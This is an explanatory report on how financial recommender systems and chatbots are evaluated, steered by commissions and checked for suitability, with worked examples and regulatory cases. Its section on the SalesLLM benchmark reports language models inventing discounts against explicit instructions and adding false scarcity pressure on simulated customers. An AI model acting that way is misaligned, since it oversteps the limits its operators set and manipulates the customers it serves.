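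estimated purchases per customer = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (purchase ÷ p)

n is the total number of customers in the log, purchase is 1 if the customer bought and 0 if not, and p is the propensity.

Suppose Dora and Emil would each open a savings account if they saw one in the app, and not otherwise. The old system shows it to Dora with a probability of 0.8 and to Emil with a probability of 0.2, and shows them a credit card the rest of the time. A new system would show the savings account to both, so the right answer is two accounts. Dora's purchase gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and Emil's gets 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. There are four possible logs:

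| Who saw the savings account | Probability | Purchases in the log | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Dora only | 64% | 1 | 1.25 |
| Emil only | 4% | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 16% | 2 | 6.25 |

Weighted by probability, the purchases in the log average 1, which is half the right answer, and the corrected totals average exactly 2. The correction works because it gives Emil's rare purchase extra weight, which makes up for the four times out of five when he would have bought but saw something else.

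However, no single log gives the right answer. The corrected total is usually 1.25 and occasionally 6.25. With many customers these errors tend to cancel out, but very small propensities remain a problem. If the old system showed a product to some customers with a probability of 0.001, one purchase among them counts as a thousand. Researchers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the original bias.

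The correction fails completely when the propensity is zero. For example, PicPay's learned filter never shows a loan to customers whose estimated probability of taking it is below 4%, so its log contains no evidence of what they would have done. The company's random filter for new products shows each item with a set probability, which produces data that is much more useful.

The method also requires the firm to know the propensities or estimate them from its records. Estimation works only if the records contain everything that affected both which product was recommended and whether the customer bought it. *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, an online textbook, calls this condition unconfoundedness. It fails if, for example, a branch employee mentions life insurance because a customer is visibly pregnant and nobody records the reason. The method also requires that one customer's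 recommendation doesn't affect other customers' results, which may not be true if a broker recommends a rarely traded share to thousands of people at once.

Firms can avoid most of these problems by adding some randomness to who gets an offer. Choosing customers entirely at random wastes money on unlikely buyers and skips likely ones. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) proposes keeping the existing model but turning its decisions into probabilities, so that customers with high scores usually get the offer and customers with low scores sometimes do. In finance, the randomness has to stay within the rules on eligibility and suitability, so a bank shouldn't offer loans to people who can't afford them just to improve its data.

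Even with a perfect correction, the formula only estimates how many people would buy. To judge whether the buyers were better off, the firm has to replace the purchase in the formula with a measure of what happened to them afterwards.

### When harm appears years later

An A/B test assigns customers at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. It needs no correction for old logs, and it is the most reliable way to find out whether a recommendation causes purchases. But it only covers the outcomes the firm measures, for as long as the firm measures them. PicPay's tests ran for 14 days and counted conversions, while a borrower's first missed payment may not come for a year.

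Early results can also be misleading. *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 40,708 people in Britain who had just opened a credit card. For one group, the lender removed the visible option to pay only the minimum automatically each month, and the researchers tested whether these customers would pay off more of their debt.

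At first the change seemed to work very well, with 9.6% of customers signing up to pay the minimum automatically, compared with 36.9% in the control group. A forecast based only on these choices would have predicted about 4.5% less debt. After six months, the share of customers who paid exactly the minimum was down by 23%, but there was no significant change in debt. Many customers had chosen a fixed payment barely above the minimum, and some who chose higher automatic payments made fewer manual payments. Fewer customers signed up for automatic payments at all, so more missed payments. The main reason debt didn't fall significantly seems to be that customers had no spare cash. In a subgroup with linked bank accounts, half had almost no money in their accounts at some point in the 90 days before opening the card.

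A lender that stopped the test after a week would have judged it a success. One of the two lenders in the study withdrew early, after similarly large effects on sign-ups, so what happened to its customers' debts is unknown. A recommender could likewise appear successful if it persuaded many people to open savings accounts that they then left empty.

Harm is also hard to detect because it affects few people. Suppose a bank shows a loan to 100,000 randomly chosen customers and withholds it from another 100,000. As a result, 500 more people borrow and 50 of them fall into arrears. If 2% of customers are in arrears anyway, each group has about 2,000 cases, and the difference between the groups will typically vary by about 63 through chance. The test would probably miss the harm, even though it affected one in ten of the extra borrowers. With a million customers in each group, the bank could detect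 the harm, because there would be 500 extra cases and the chance variation would be only about 200.

A bank can learn more by keeping a record of which customers were in each group after the test ends. Because it chose the groups at random, it can still fairly compare their arrears three years later, although the difference will shrink if the control group later gets the same offers. Customers who move to another bank disappear from its records, so outside data help. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues used credit reports to check customers' debts on other cards.

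This won't work for a pension held for thirty years, because the firm will have replaced both the product and the recommender long before the result is known. The firm has to rely on earlier signs of harm, and the credit card experiment shows that these need testing too.

### Outcomes that a firm can measure

Several useful measures are already in most firms' records:

| Measure | What it can reveal | When it is available | How it can mislead |
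|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and total cost | A cheaper suitable product existed | Immediately | The cheapest product may not be the best |
| Cancellations and switching | The customer regretted the purchase | Weeks to a year | People also stay out of habit or to avoid exit fees |
| Arrears | The loan wasn't affordable | Months to years | Job losses and illness cause arrears too |
| Complaints | The customer misunderstood the product or felt misled | Months to years | Customers who never notice a problem don't complain |
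| Refused claims | The policy didn't cover what the customer needed | Years, if ever | Customers who never claim don't appear |

These measures have the same weakness as conversion unless the firm also calculates them for a similar group that didn't get the recommendation. A low arrears rate among people who took a recommended loan may only mean that the bank recommended loans to people with high credit scores.

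Cost is the most practical measure to start with because the firm can calculate it right away. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2021) used it to study a US exchange where agents help retired people choose private health plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. In 2015, the average customer chose a plan that cost $1,260 more in premiums and expected medical bills than the best available one. Agents and customers gave six to seven times as much weight to premiums as to those bills.

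By 2017, the exchange had built a recommendation tool into its agents' software. Choices that year were $278 better on average than if people had weighed costs as they did in 2015. All the agents got the tool, so this compares years and is not a randomised test, although the researchers found no general move towards better plans in the same markets. The researchers also own stakes in the company that makes the tool.

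A second measure was whether customers later switched plans. Customers in plans that the tool hadn't recommended were more than twice as likely to switch the following year as those in recommended plans. This suggests that the recommended plans suited people better, but if the same tool advised customers again a year later, it may have prompted some of the switching.

Switching can also be a sign of success. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a tool for choosing Medicare drug plans. According to *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), customers who received individual recommendations switched more, saved more and were more satisfied. In this trial, switching meant leaving an old plan that had become poor value.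 A firm therefore has to decide in advance whether a switch counts for or against the recommendation, and should look at costs alongside switching.

The trial also found that the people who would have benefited most were less likely to use the tool. An average gain among users would leave them out, so a firm should measure results for everyone it offered the tool to.

Refused claims are the hardest measure to use because few customers claim in any year. Someone may pay for travel insurance for ten years without learning that it excludes their heart condition, because they never need treatment abroad. The firm could catch this on the day of the sale by comparing the policy's exclusions with what it already knows about the customer.

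## Commissions, promoted products and steering

Steering means directing customers to products that pay the recommender more but are worse for the customers. A firm can do this even when it knows which product would leave a customer best off. A ranking formula that includes commission can cause steering even if nobody at the firm intends to mislead anyone.

### How commission enters a ranking

Suppose a comparison site can put one of three credit cards at the top of its page. The card issuers pay the site a commission for each customer who takes their card. The figures are made up, and the customer's yearly value is what a typical taker gains after fees and interest, compared with keeping their present card:

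| Card | Take-up probability | Commission | Yearly value to the customer | Expected commission per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | £20 | £90 | £1.00 |
| B | 0.04 | £60 | £40 | £2.40 |
| C | 0.03 | £100 | −£30 | £3.00 |

Ranking by expected commission, which is the take-up probability times the commission, puts card C first. Per 1,000 viewers, C earns the site £3,000, but its 30 takers lose a total of £900 a year. Card A would earn the site £1,000, and its 50 takers would gain a total of £4,500 a year.

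The site can include the customer's side by changing the score to:

score = take-up probability × (commission + λ × customer value)

Here λ is the amount of commission, in pounds, that the site will give up for £1 of customer value. The order changes as λ rises:

| λ | Card A | Card B | Card C | Top card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.00 | C |
| 0.3 | 2.35 | 2.88 | 2.73 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.20 | 2.55 | A |
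| 1 | 5.50 | 4.00 | 2.10 | A |

Card B overtakes C at λ = 0.24, and A overtakes B at about 0.48. A site with λ = 0.3 therefore no longer promotes the harmful card but does not yet promote the best one. The threshold depends on how long people keep their cards, because the commission is a single payment and the value recurs. For cards kept five years, the threshold falls below 0.1.

A weight like this has two weaknesses. Issuers can offset it by raising their commissions. At λ = 0.5, card C returns to the top if its commission rises from £100 to £124. C's score also stays above zero until λ passes 3.3, so the card would still appear lower down the page. A rule that removes any card with a negative customer value avoids both problems. The site knows its commissions exactly, but both the weight and the rule also need an estimate of customer value, which is the hardest number in the formula to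 get.

### Profit as an objective

*Economic Recommender Systems* covers 135 papers on such objectives and sorts their methods into five approaches. Two focus on the customer, modelling either how sensitive people are to price or when a purchase is useful (someone who has just bought a phone doesn't need another). The other three focus on the firm, adding profit to the model, promoting particular items through discounts or prominent placement, or aiming for the customer's long-term value to the company.

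The customer-centred methods raise profit by making a sale more likely. In the three-card example, they would improve the estimates of take-up. The firm-centred methods steer customers towards items that benefit the firm, and according to the review, these may not be the best items for the customer.

A firm can factor profit into its recommendations while training the model, for instance by weighting each past sale by its margin, or afterwards by re-ranking the model's list. Re-ranking is much easier to check, because an auditor can compare the list before and after.

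The review also points out that customers who notice recommendations leaning towards profitable items may lose trust, resist the advice or leave. This risk should lead a far-sighted firm to choose a λ above zero even without a regulator. The incentive is probably weaker in finance than in a shop, because a customer with a poor credit card may never find out that a better one was on the list. Another concern in the review is that rewarding high margins may encourage sellers to raise prices. The issuer of card C, for example, would probably recover its extra £24 of commission from its cardholders.

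### Credit Karma and LendEDU

The FTC's case against Credit Karma concerned the wording of its "pre-approved" offers, not their order. According to the FTC, the company's own A/B tests showed that people were more likely to click on "preapproved" than on a claim that their odds were "excellent". Credit Karma held over 2,500 data points on each consumer, and its training materials for customer service staff listed complaints from people declined for "pre-approved" cards as a common issue. The FTC's allegations cover February 2018 to April 2021.

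A system that picks whichever wording gets the most clicks would have made the same choice by itself. The order is therefore useful in requiring Credit Karma to keep records of its A/B tests and other research on users, in addition to paying $3 million. The FTC finalized the order by a vote of 4–0. In October, the FTC (2024) announced that it was sending out more than $2.5 million, and CBS News' *FTC sends $2.5 million to Credit Karma customers* reports nearly 51,000 recipients. That is about $50 each, which may compensate people for wasted time but hardly makes up for a lower credit score.

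In 2020, the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a US site that compared student loans, called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to lenders. The company agreed to pay $350,000.

Both cases rest on false statements. A site that ranks by commission without claiming to be objective is harder to pursue.

### Two withdrawn attempts at broader rules

The CFPB's *Preferencing and steering practices by digital intermediaries* (2024), also known as Circular 2024-01, argued that a comparison site can break US law by giving better placement to products that earn it more money. The law forbids financial firms to take unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on them to act in the consumer's interests. Reliance can be reasonable even if the site never claims to be objective, for example because it offers to "match" people with the "right" product. Enforcers also wouldn't need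 to prove that customers suffered substantial harm.

The circular covered websites, apps and chatbots, as well as lead generators, which sell potential borrowers' details to lenders. One of its examples is a lender that pays only if a site delivers at least 1,000 applications in 14 days. Suppose the fee is $20 per application and the site has 950 on day 13. The site earns $20,000 if it finds 50 more and nothing otherwise, so each of those 50 is worth $400 to it. A commission-weighted ranking would recommend that lender's loan to almost everyone for a day, regardless of the loan's quality.

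The CFPB left out advertisements that are clearly separate from the results. It was also less concerned about sites that take payment but ignore it when they rank products.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with 66 other documents, including the policy statement on abusive practices that the circular relied on. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it would not prioritise enforcing the guidance during its review.

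The CFPB wrote that much of its past guidance had gone beyond the law, but it didn't say whether this circular was an example. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's legal library, therefore goes a little too far in saying that the notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents.

The withdrawal has limited practical effect because the circular was never binding and withdrawing it didn't change the law it interpreted. State attorneys general can still bring the same kind of case. The 67 withdrawn documents don't include the CFPB's 2023 opinion on mortgage comparison sites, which relies on a separate law against kickbacks in home buying.

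In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, proposed a stricter rule. Brokers and advisers that used predictive software with investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest that put the firm's interests first, not just disclose it. The proposal applied to almost any algorithm or model that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Critics objected that this could include a spreadsheet, which was a fair complaint about the definition but didn't address the concern about conflicts.

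The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it did not intend to issue final rules on them. Brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers still have a fiduciary duty to their clients. These duties also apply when firms use software, but a regulator has to show that a particular recommendation or practice breached them.

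### Chatbots that sell

New York State's Department of Financial Services has asked firms to describe the uses, benefits and risks of AI agents that deal with consumers, and possible safeguards. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reported on 7 December that Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, had issued the request for information the week before. The department has already found consumers using agents to discover products and compare prices, and financial firms using them to give personalised advice. Its questions also cover data and training, agents' actions and the controls on them, and cybersecurity.

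None of those headings mentions payment, but PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the regulators also want to know who is paying when assistants recommend credit cards and bank accounts. Outsiders can't easily tell from the answers, because chatbots name some banks far more often than others even without payment. A bank that keeps coming up may have paid for it or may just be famous. A regulator can ask to see the contracts. For now, the department is only collecting information that it plans to use in future policy.

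Developers are also measuring how well language models sell. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SalesLLM, a benchmark built at the Chinese company Bairong. A model plays the salesperson in up to 20 rounds of conversation with a simulated customer. The test has 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English, drawn from a larger pool of consumer goods and financial services. The 20,000 financial products in that pool are 53% bank deposits, 31% shares, 14% insurance and 3% bond funds.

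The researchers control how hard the sale is by giving each simulated customer an initial inclination to buy, from 0.80 for "easy" customers to 0.05 for "adversarial" ones. The final score is:

score = 0.5 × buying intent + 0.5 × selling performance

The buying intent score runs from 2 for a customer who ends the conversation with insults to 10 for one who clearly wants to buy. The selling performance score, also out of 10, depends on whether the customer commits verbally, agrees to a definite next step, reveals useful facts such as budget and risk tolerance, and drops earlier objections.

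The score does not depend on whether the product is good for the customer, which corresponds to λ = 0 in the three-card example. Suppose a saver may need his money next year, and a model advises him against a three-year deposit. He ends with no intention to buy, which gives the model 6 for intent. If its selling score is 3, its overall score is the average, 4.5. A model that persuades him to take the deposit might get 10 for intent and 8 for selling, for an overall score of 9. The benchmark does give credit for finding out the customer's risk tolerance and how long he can invest, but only as part of a sale.

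Five of the 15 models outscored human salespeople in Chinese, and the two best scored 6.74 against the humans' 6.33. The salespeople had at least a year's experience but were not experts, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The ranking also depends heavily on which simulated customer is used, as scores with two of them had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese and only 0.24 in English.

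Some of the models offered discounts that weren't in their product information, despite explicit instructions to keep to it. A bank would then have to honour the offer or disappoint the customer. Pressure sometimes made customers less willing to buy. When one model returned to a customer who had asked for time, it added a limited-time discount and claims of scarcity, and the customer, who had been politely putting it off, refused outright. Testing models on sales can therefore discourage crude pressure, but it gives developers no reason to avoid pressure that works.

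### The case for commissions

Comparison sites are usually free to use because providers pay them. Without that money, customers would have to pay for the comparison or visit each bank themselves, and most likely they would not compare at all. A post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, criticised the CFPB's circular as an attempt to restrict "common and useful advertising practices" without formal rulemaking. In the three-card example, the site loses two-thirds of its income per viewer if it puts card A first.

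A fee per sale also has an advantage over a fee per click. The site earns nothing from rejected applications, so it has a reason to show people products they can get. Under such a contract, Credit Karma would have had less reason to use its misleading wording.

Banks have a stronger case when they openly promote their own products. Customers expect to see a bank's own loans in its app, just as PicPay's customers can expect to see PicPay's own promoted items. They have less reason to rely on the app as a neutral guide, and the CFPB's argument depended on that reliance. The case is weaker if the app describes a loan as "chosen for you" or "your best option" when the bank's margin partly determined the choice.

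Commissions can fund a comparison site without distorting its rankings if they are all the same. With a flat fee of £60 for every card, the expected commission per viewer is £3.00 for card A, £2.40 for B and £1.80 for C. The site still earns £3,000 per 1,000 viewers, and the best card comes first. But card A's issuer would have to pay three times as much, and may refuse if a cheap card leaves it little profit. With a flat fee, the site also ranks cards by how many people take them, so a harmful card with a tempting welcome bonus could still come first.

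### Disclosure, bans and limits on ranking

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but experiments on it have been discouraging. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

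Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the FTC, ran a similar test in 2004 with more than 500 recent mortgage customers. Disclosing a broker's pay put people off the broker's loan even when it was the cheapest, which made them more likely to choose a more expensive one. Labelling card A "we earn £20 from this card" could likewise turn customers against it.

Advisers can also avoid disclosure by switching products. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017), sent trained people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. Most agents recommended unsuitable policies that paid high commissions. When the regulator required agents to disclose commissions on one type of policy, the agents recommended other high-commission policies that the rule didn't cover. A recommender that learns from sales could do the same without anyone deciding to.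 Disclosure may still help regulators and journalists, who can compare many offers, but these results are a good reason not to rely on it to protect customers.

Commission bans are better at reducing the incentive to steer customers. Britain stopped product providers from paying commission to advisers on new retail investments at the end of 2012, and the Netherlands introduced a similar ban in 2013. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that advisers' recommendations had become less biased and that sales had moved away from products that had paid high commissions.

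The commission ban seems to have reduced the use of financial advice. In 2016, the Financial Advice Market Review, by the Treasury and the FCA, reported that the share of retail investment products sold without advice had risen from about 40% in 2011–12 to about two-thirds. Other changes probably contributed, since the same reform raised the qualifications that advisers needed, and buying online was getting easier. People with small sums to invest are the most likely to lose out, because a fee they have to pay openly takes a larger share of their money.

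A commission ban also leaves large gaps. Britain's doesn't cover credit cards or most insurance, where comparison sites still rely on commission. It also can't remove the profit a bank makes on its own loans, which has the same effect as commission in a ranking formula.

Limits on ranking allow commissions but stop them from affecting the order in which products appear. Since late 2016, British sites that compare payday loans have had to rank them by total cost, regardless of what lenders pay the site. This suits payday loans, which are simple enough that cost is most of what matters. The best credit card depends on whether the customer repays in full each month, so a single ranking by price would be wrong for many people.

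There is little direct evidence on whether such limits leave customers better off. The indirect evidence is encouraging, because PicPay's shuffling experiment showed that position has a large effect on what people click. A site can get around a limit by leaving out providers that don't pay, so the rule also has to cover which products are listed.

Regulators could check compliance by setting every commission in the firm's own software to the same amount, running the ranking again and counting how often the top product changes. In the three-card example, the whole order reverses. If the order barely changes, that is good evidence that commissions aren't driving the firm's recommendations. The test requires access to the ranking model and the commission tables, which customers and outside researchers rarely have.

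## Suitability: whether the product fits the customer

A product is suitable if it fits the customer's needs, finances, knowledge and ability to bear losses. Suitability is separate from preference (whether the customer wants the product), eligibility (whether the provider would accept the customer) and profitability (whether the sale earns the firm money), so a ranking that ignores commission can still put an unsuitable product first.

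Suppose a 62-year-old tells an investment app that she likes risk. She has £20,000 and needs £19,000 of it in two years to pay off her mortgage. The app could show her a share fund or a savings account. The firm's earnings in the table are made up:

| Question | Share fund | Savings account |
|---|---|---|
| Does she want it? | Yes, she likes risk | Not much |
| Would the provider accept her? | Yes | Yes |
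| What does the firm earn in two years? | £200 | £80 |
| Does it fit her? | No | Yes |

If the fund returns 6% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%, and the savings account pays 3%, then after two years she would have about £22,470 on average from the fund or £21,220 from the savings account. To get the extra £1,250 on average, she would take roughly a one in three chance of ending up with less than £20,000, and about a 7% chance of losing £4,000 or more. She might enjoy the gamble, but a £4,000 loss would force her to borrow or keep working. Her capacity for loss, which is how much she can lose without harm to her standard of living, is only about £1,000.

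A model that predicts purchases would probably recommend the share fund, because people who say they like risk buy more share funds. The customer might well buy it, which would make the prediction correct.

The answer also depends on money the app has no record of. If she had another £150,000 at a different bank, a loss of £4,000 would hardly matter and the share fund could be a reasonable choice.

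### What the law requires

Under MiFID II, a firm that gives investment advice in the European Union must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). The firm may recommend only investments that fit the answers, and must explain the fit to the client in writing. If it can't get the information, it must not make the recommendation. Using software doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility.

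Weaker rules apply when the firm gives no advice. For complex products, it only has to check whether the client understands the risks. For simple ones, such as most ordinary funds, it can usually carry out a client's order without any check. The 62-year-old could therefore buy the share fund by herself, although an adviser could not recommend it to her.

Under the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive, an insurance seller must establish the customer's "demands and needs" and propose only policies consistent with them, even when it gives no advice. For travel insurance, this can mean asking a few questions about the destination, the dates and the traveller's health. Recommending policies that similar customers bought doesn't meet this requirement unless the seller also asks such questions.

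The European Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to both laws, in May 2023, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on it in December 2025. The package tightens the conditions on commission without banning it, and makes firms compare their investment products' costs and performance with those of similar products. Member states have to write most of it into national law before firms must comply, so the older tests still apply in December 2026.

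In the United States, the duty depends on who makes the recommendation. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, a broker must understand the product and have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. A broker also breaks the rule by recommending a series of trades that is excessive as a whole, even if each trade looks sensible. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty usually lasts as long as the relationship, whereas a broker's duty applies to each recommendation. Most states have a similar best-interest rule for annuities. None of these rules covers credit cards or savings accounts.

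Britain kept its versions of the EU tests after Brexit. In July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) added the Consumer Duty, which covers sales with and without advice. The FCA requires firms to design products that meet the needs of their target customers and offer fair value, to communicate in a way that gives customers the information they need, and to avoid foreseeable harm.

A recommender can cause harm even when each product it shows is well designed. The Consumer Duty's design rules concern groups of customers, so a share fund for people investing for ten years can easily comply. But an app may still show that fund to someone who needs her money in two years.

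Since April 2026, British firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support, which falls between general information and full advice. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, describes it as recommendations on pensions and investments for groups of consumers who share characteristics. Only about 9% of British adults get traditional financial advice, so the potential audience is large.

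Targeted support requires well-defined groups. A firm might suggest a share fund to everyone aged 55 to 65 with more than £10,000 in cash, but this group could include a 62-year-old who needs her money within five years. Adding the condition "doesn't need the money for at least five years" would exclude her. A recommender that ranks funds separately for each person goes beyond targeted support, so the firm needs permission to give full advice.

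### When a recommendation becomes advice

In the EU, and for most authorised firms in Britain, investment advice means a personal recommendation to take a particular action, such as buying or selling, with a particular investment. A recommendation is personal only if the firm presents the investment as suitable for the person or bases the recommendation on the person's circumstances. Recommendations made only to the general public don't count.

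| What the app shows | Is it regulated investment advice? |
|---|---|
| "Share funds are usually for money you can leave for five years" | No, this is general information |
| The ten best-selling funds, the same for everyone | No |
| "Recommended for you: Fund X", chosen from her age and holdings | Probably |
| "You like risk, so put your £20,000 into Fund X" | Yes |
| "Recommended for you: savings account Y" | No, a savings account isn't an investment in this sense |

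Firms that use collaborative filtering or demographic models for investments can give advice unintentionally, because "Recommended for you" is a natural label for the output. European regulators have long warned that telling customers that people like them tend to buy a product can imply that the product suits them. A disclaimer saying "this is not advice" doesn't help much if the rest of the screen implies that it is.

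Mills points out that similar questions about boundaries arise over mortgages, pensions and debt. Wrong debt advice can do harm quickly, and debt advisers told the review about clients who had first received incorrect information from a general-purpose chatbot. The advisers then had to guide these clients back to safer options.

### Who answers for a chatbot

If a bank puts a chatbot in its app, the bank is responsible for what the chatbot recommends, even if another company built the model. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA confirmed this in October. Tools built to give financial advice would probably also come under the FCA's rules, but general-purpose chatbots fall outside them.

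British law is in one respect stricter with businesses that the FCA hasn't authorised. For them, an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as advice even if it isn't personal. But it is unclear whether a general-purpose tool carries out a regulated activity, and whether its provider does so "by way of business". Mills lists this among the questions that need a proper legal answer.

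Customers therefore get different protection for the same suggestion depending on where they read it. Suppose the 62-year-old follows a bad suggestion to put her £20,000 into a share fund. If it came from her bank's app, she can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with regulated firms. If it came from a general-purpose chatbot, she cannot go to the ombudsman, although general consumer law may help in some cases. If she was using a regulated firm's app inside a chatbot, she may not know which of the two companies made the suggestion.

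Most people don't know about this difference. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 British adults for the FCA, only 40% correctly said they would have no formal route to recourse over investment suggestions from a general-purpose tool. In July, the FCA also surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to EconoTimes, 44% of them wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated.

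Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers would correct some misunderstandings, but they wouldn't give customers anyone to complain to.

Regulated firms told the Mills Review that the present regulatory boundary stops them from offering the personalised help that chatbots already give without the same duties. Someone who can't afford an adviser may therefore get the most specific suggestions from the source with the fewest obligations. Mills leaves open two remedies, bringing chatbots under the rules and letting regulated firms personalise more. He suggests revisiting targeted support when AI makes fewer errors, so that firms can tailor it to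 individuals.

He also recommends that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months of July 2026, so by early January 2027 at the latest. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the FCA "will" carry out this review, but he recommends only that it consider one. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* lists the possible outcomes: new guidance, a request to the government to change the boundary, or no change.

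California's main consumer regulator has signalled that if a person needs a licence to perform a service, using AI to perform it may not remove that requirement, according to PYMNTS's *California Tests Whether AI Can Cross Professional Licensing Lines* (2026). If this principle were applied to investment advice, the licence requirement would depend on what the software does, not on whether its maker calls it general-purpose.

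### What the FCA told firms about AI in 2026

The FCA doesn't plan extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty and senior managers' personal accountability. In October it published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice based partly on its supervision of firms. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and they create no new requirements.

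Testing a recommender's results separately for different groups of customers can reveal problems that an overall average hides. Suppose an app makes one recommendation to each of 10,000 customers, and 97% of the recommendations are suitable. Of the 300 unsuitable ones, 200 might go to the 400 customers who are within three years of retirement. Half of that group would then have received unsuitable recommendations.

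The guidance also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This matters for suitability because a provider's model update can change what a bank's chatbot recommends without the bank doing anything. Mills adds that a model can get worse even without an update, as products and customers' behaviour change. Testing suitability only at launch is therefore not enough.

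In November the FCA set out expectations for AI agents, which can act for customers as well as advise them. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Firms that use agents must communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

Agents make suitability harder because a customer may give consent once and the agent may act on it for years. If the 62-year-old gave an agent permission at 55 to invest her spare cash, that permission could still apply when she no longer has any to spare. Mills warns that one-off consent may not be enough for such services, and that customers may lose money before they notice anything wrong.

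Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement over AI failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. These failings could range from missing records to bad recommendations, so the number of firms is weak evidence of how often customers get unsuitable products.

### Putting suitability into software

The simplest method is a hard filter, which removes unsuitable products before the model ranks the rest. A filter for capacity for loss can use a short formula:

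largest amount in the product = loss the customer can afford ÷ largest fall the firm assumes

Suppose a 62-year-old customer can afford to lose £1,000. If the firm assumes that a share fund could fall by 40% in two years, she can put at most £2,500 into it. The app should recommend a savings account for the rest of her money, even if she is willing to take more risk.

The suitability filter has to run before the software shortens the list of products. If the app first picks the three products a customer is most likely to buy, all three may be share funds that are unsuitable for her, and filtering them afterwards leaves nothing to show. Product managers may then want to switch off the filter, even though the order of the steps caused the problem.

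A penalty is gentler. The software subtracts something from the score of a product that fits badly:

score = probability of purchase − λ × mismatch

Here mismatch is 0 for a good fit and 1 for a bad one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose her probability of buying is 0.12 for the share fund and 0.04 for savings, and λ is 0.10. The fund scores 0.02 and savings 0.04, so savings come first. If another customer with the same finances has a 0.30 probability of buying the fund, it scores 0.20 and ranks well ahead of savings.

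A suitability penalty protects the keenest customers least, although they are the most likely to buy. It works better for matters of degree, such as a slightly higher fee or a fund that overlaps with one the customer already owns, but capacity for loss needs a hard filter.

Human reviewers can catch things that neither method can, such as a customer mentioning a coming divorce on the phone, but they are slow. If an app with a million customers refers 1% of them to staff and each case takes ten minutes, one person would need about 220 working days to review them every time the app refreshes its recommendations. Mills notes that review also weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. A reviewer who sees only the customer's risk score and the recommended fund will approve the share fund for the 62-year-old, because the fund matches the score.

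### Where the checks fail

Many questionnaires add up points, which lets one answer cancel out another. Suppose the 62-year-old scores 5 out of 5 for attitude to risk, 4 for experience, 2 for other savings and 1 for how long she can invest. Her average is 3, which might put her in a "balanced" portfolio with about half in shares. Using her lowest score instead would give her 1 and keep her out of shares. In 2011, the FCA's predecessor found weaknesses in nine of 11 risk-profiling tools that could lead to flawed results. Chatbots can make the same mistake through heuristic collapse, when they base nearly everything on the customer's stated attitude to risk.

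Customer data goes out of date. If a customer said in 2022 that she would need her money in six years, by 2026 she needs it in two. Unless the software updates the figure as time passes, her record still shows six. Software can't work out changes in income or health this way, so the firm has to ask her again.

**Products held with other firms.** The missing £150,000 would make a suitable fund look unsuitable. A missing record of a large debt at another lender is more dangerous, because it makes an unsuitable investment look suitable. Open banking reveals only some of what customers hold or owe elsewhere.

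A firm can truthfully tell an auditor that it has a suitability filter even if the filter removes almost nothing. Suppose the filter removes high-risk products for customers with a low risk score. If the firm labels only two of its 500 products high-risk and gives only 5% of its customers a low risk score, the filter removes 0.02% of all combinations of customer and product.

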